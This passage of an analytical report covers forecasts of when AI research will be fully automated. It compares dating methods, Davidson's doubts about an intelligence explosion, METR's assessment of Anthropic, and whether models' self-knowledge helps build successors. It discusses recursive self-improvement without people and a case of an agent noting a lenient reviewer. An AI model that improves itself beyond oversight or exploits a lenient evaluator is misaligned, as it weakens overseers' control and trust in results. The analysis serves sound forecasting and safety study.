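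They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
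| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The last date moves later if the model also has to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The methods agree fairly well, but most of them start from Anthropic's data, so an error in that data would shift several dates together.

The group had been much more cautious three months earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. A result this unlikely may mean that the model was wrong, as its developers now think. The new measurement may also be too high, since it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses.

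Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed, but disagrees about how much follows from that. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort raises capability. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and the third a bit stronger.

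His doubts concern the second link. METR's result counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. It does not test the more moderate view that scarce compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. It also does not address the possibility, which he and Eth raised in 2025, that some algorithms work only at larger scales. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but was not confident that there would be none. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

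Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way", and he gives no date. His reading is the better supported of the two. One year of faster progress at one company is good evidence of how useful AI has become to researchers there, but much weaker evidence of whether each gain will speed up the next once the easy ideas are gone and the chips are fully used. Google's steady index is another reason for caution, because it suggests that heavy use of AI does not speed up every laboratory equally.

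### What the work requires a model to know about itself

According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers describe "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and states that "we are not there yet".

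AI agents help mostly with ordinary engineering. They read and edit code, run experiments and compare scores. The records that Anthropic opened to METR show some of what a laboratory monitors while it builds a model. According to a list quoted by Mowshowitz, they include metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each domain, and benchmark scores for internal models. A person or a rival's AI with access to these records could use them equally well. The same is true of interpretability tools, which do not rely on asking the model anything.

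Claude may use such records to work on a future Claude, but it would be studying a different network from its own. Knowing its own habits might still help, for example if it checks the kinds of code where it often makes mistakes. The published figures on AI's share of the work and the rate of progress do not separate this benefit from general skill at programming and research.

*Hyperagents* documents a case of self-diagnosis that preceded an improvement. An agent wrote notes on its lenient paper reviewer just before a stricter version appeared. But those notes drew on the reviewer's results, which any engineer could have read.

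*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' explanations of their own decisions were more useful than outsiders' explanations, and the same could be true when models explain their own mistakes. To find out whether this helps AI research, a laboratory could collect a model's failures and ask both that model and an equally capable one to explain them from the same transcripts. Engineers who didn't know which model had written which explanation would then try to fix the faults. If they fixed more faults using the model's own explanations, its self-knowledge would have contributed measurably to the next model.
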